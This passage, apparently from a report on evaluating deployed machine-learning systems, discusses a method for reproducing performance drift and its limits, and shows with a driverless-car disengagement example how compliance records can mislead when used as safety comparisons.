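| Twelve public data sets | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Reproducing both was usually best for other faults and measures too, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

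The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8 of a twelve-week example with the music service, where the answers arrived 37 days late. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before, and the researchers could not find out why. The method can reproduce only changes that engineers can observe in the inputs or the logs, so it would also miss the cell's new rule about scratches. Repairs need testing too, because repairing an outdated data feed in week 12 would have lowered the F1 score.

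The main experiments assumed that engineers had identified every fault, and nobody has yet tried the method on a live system. With four faults at once, the error grew as the engineers identified fewer of them. The method looks promising as an addition to monitoring. A plant could test the method before release by reproducing past incidents whose effects it has since measured.

### When compliance records stand in for measurement

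Companies and regulators also judge systems by legally required records. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these records often can't support the comparisons people make with them. The recorded event may not measure safety, the number of opportunities for it to occur may be unknown, conditions may differ, and companies may record events differently. This is a position paper without new data, so its argument still needs to be tested on a case.

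California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, when the automated system gives up control or a person takes over.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 900,000 miles, 180 disengagements | 100,000 miles, 25 disengagements |
| Motorways | 100,000 miles, 2 disengagements | 900,000 miles, 20 disengagements |
| Total | 182 disengagements | 45 disengagements |

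Company B appears four times as good overall, but company A goes further between disengagements both in the city (5,000 miles against 4,000) and on motorways (50,000 against 45,000). B's overall rate is lower only because it drives mostly on motorways. Even the comparison by road type may mislead, because a cautious test driver who takes over early adds disengagements and may prevent crashes.

The argument therefore holds for this case, even if every entry in the record is accurate. Such records are still useful. A sudden rise in one company's disengagements on the same roads is a good reason to investigate, and crash reports are more informative when combined with the miles driven. Lin and colleagues cite a study that did this for 7.14 million Waymo miles and compared the results with human benchmarks. Waymo's involvement gave the researchers the mileage they needed, but also an interest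 in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend open methods and independent replication where possible.

A drug plant can make the same mistake by treating signatures as evidence of accuracy. The quality team approved every rating by the deviation tool, but this record measured how often people signed, not how often the tool was right. To measure the cell's performance later, the plant needs to log the number of vials for each product and light level and re-inspect a random sample of accepted vials. It has to set this up before release because nobody can re-inspect a vial after a hospital has used it.
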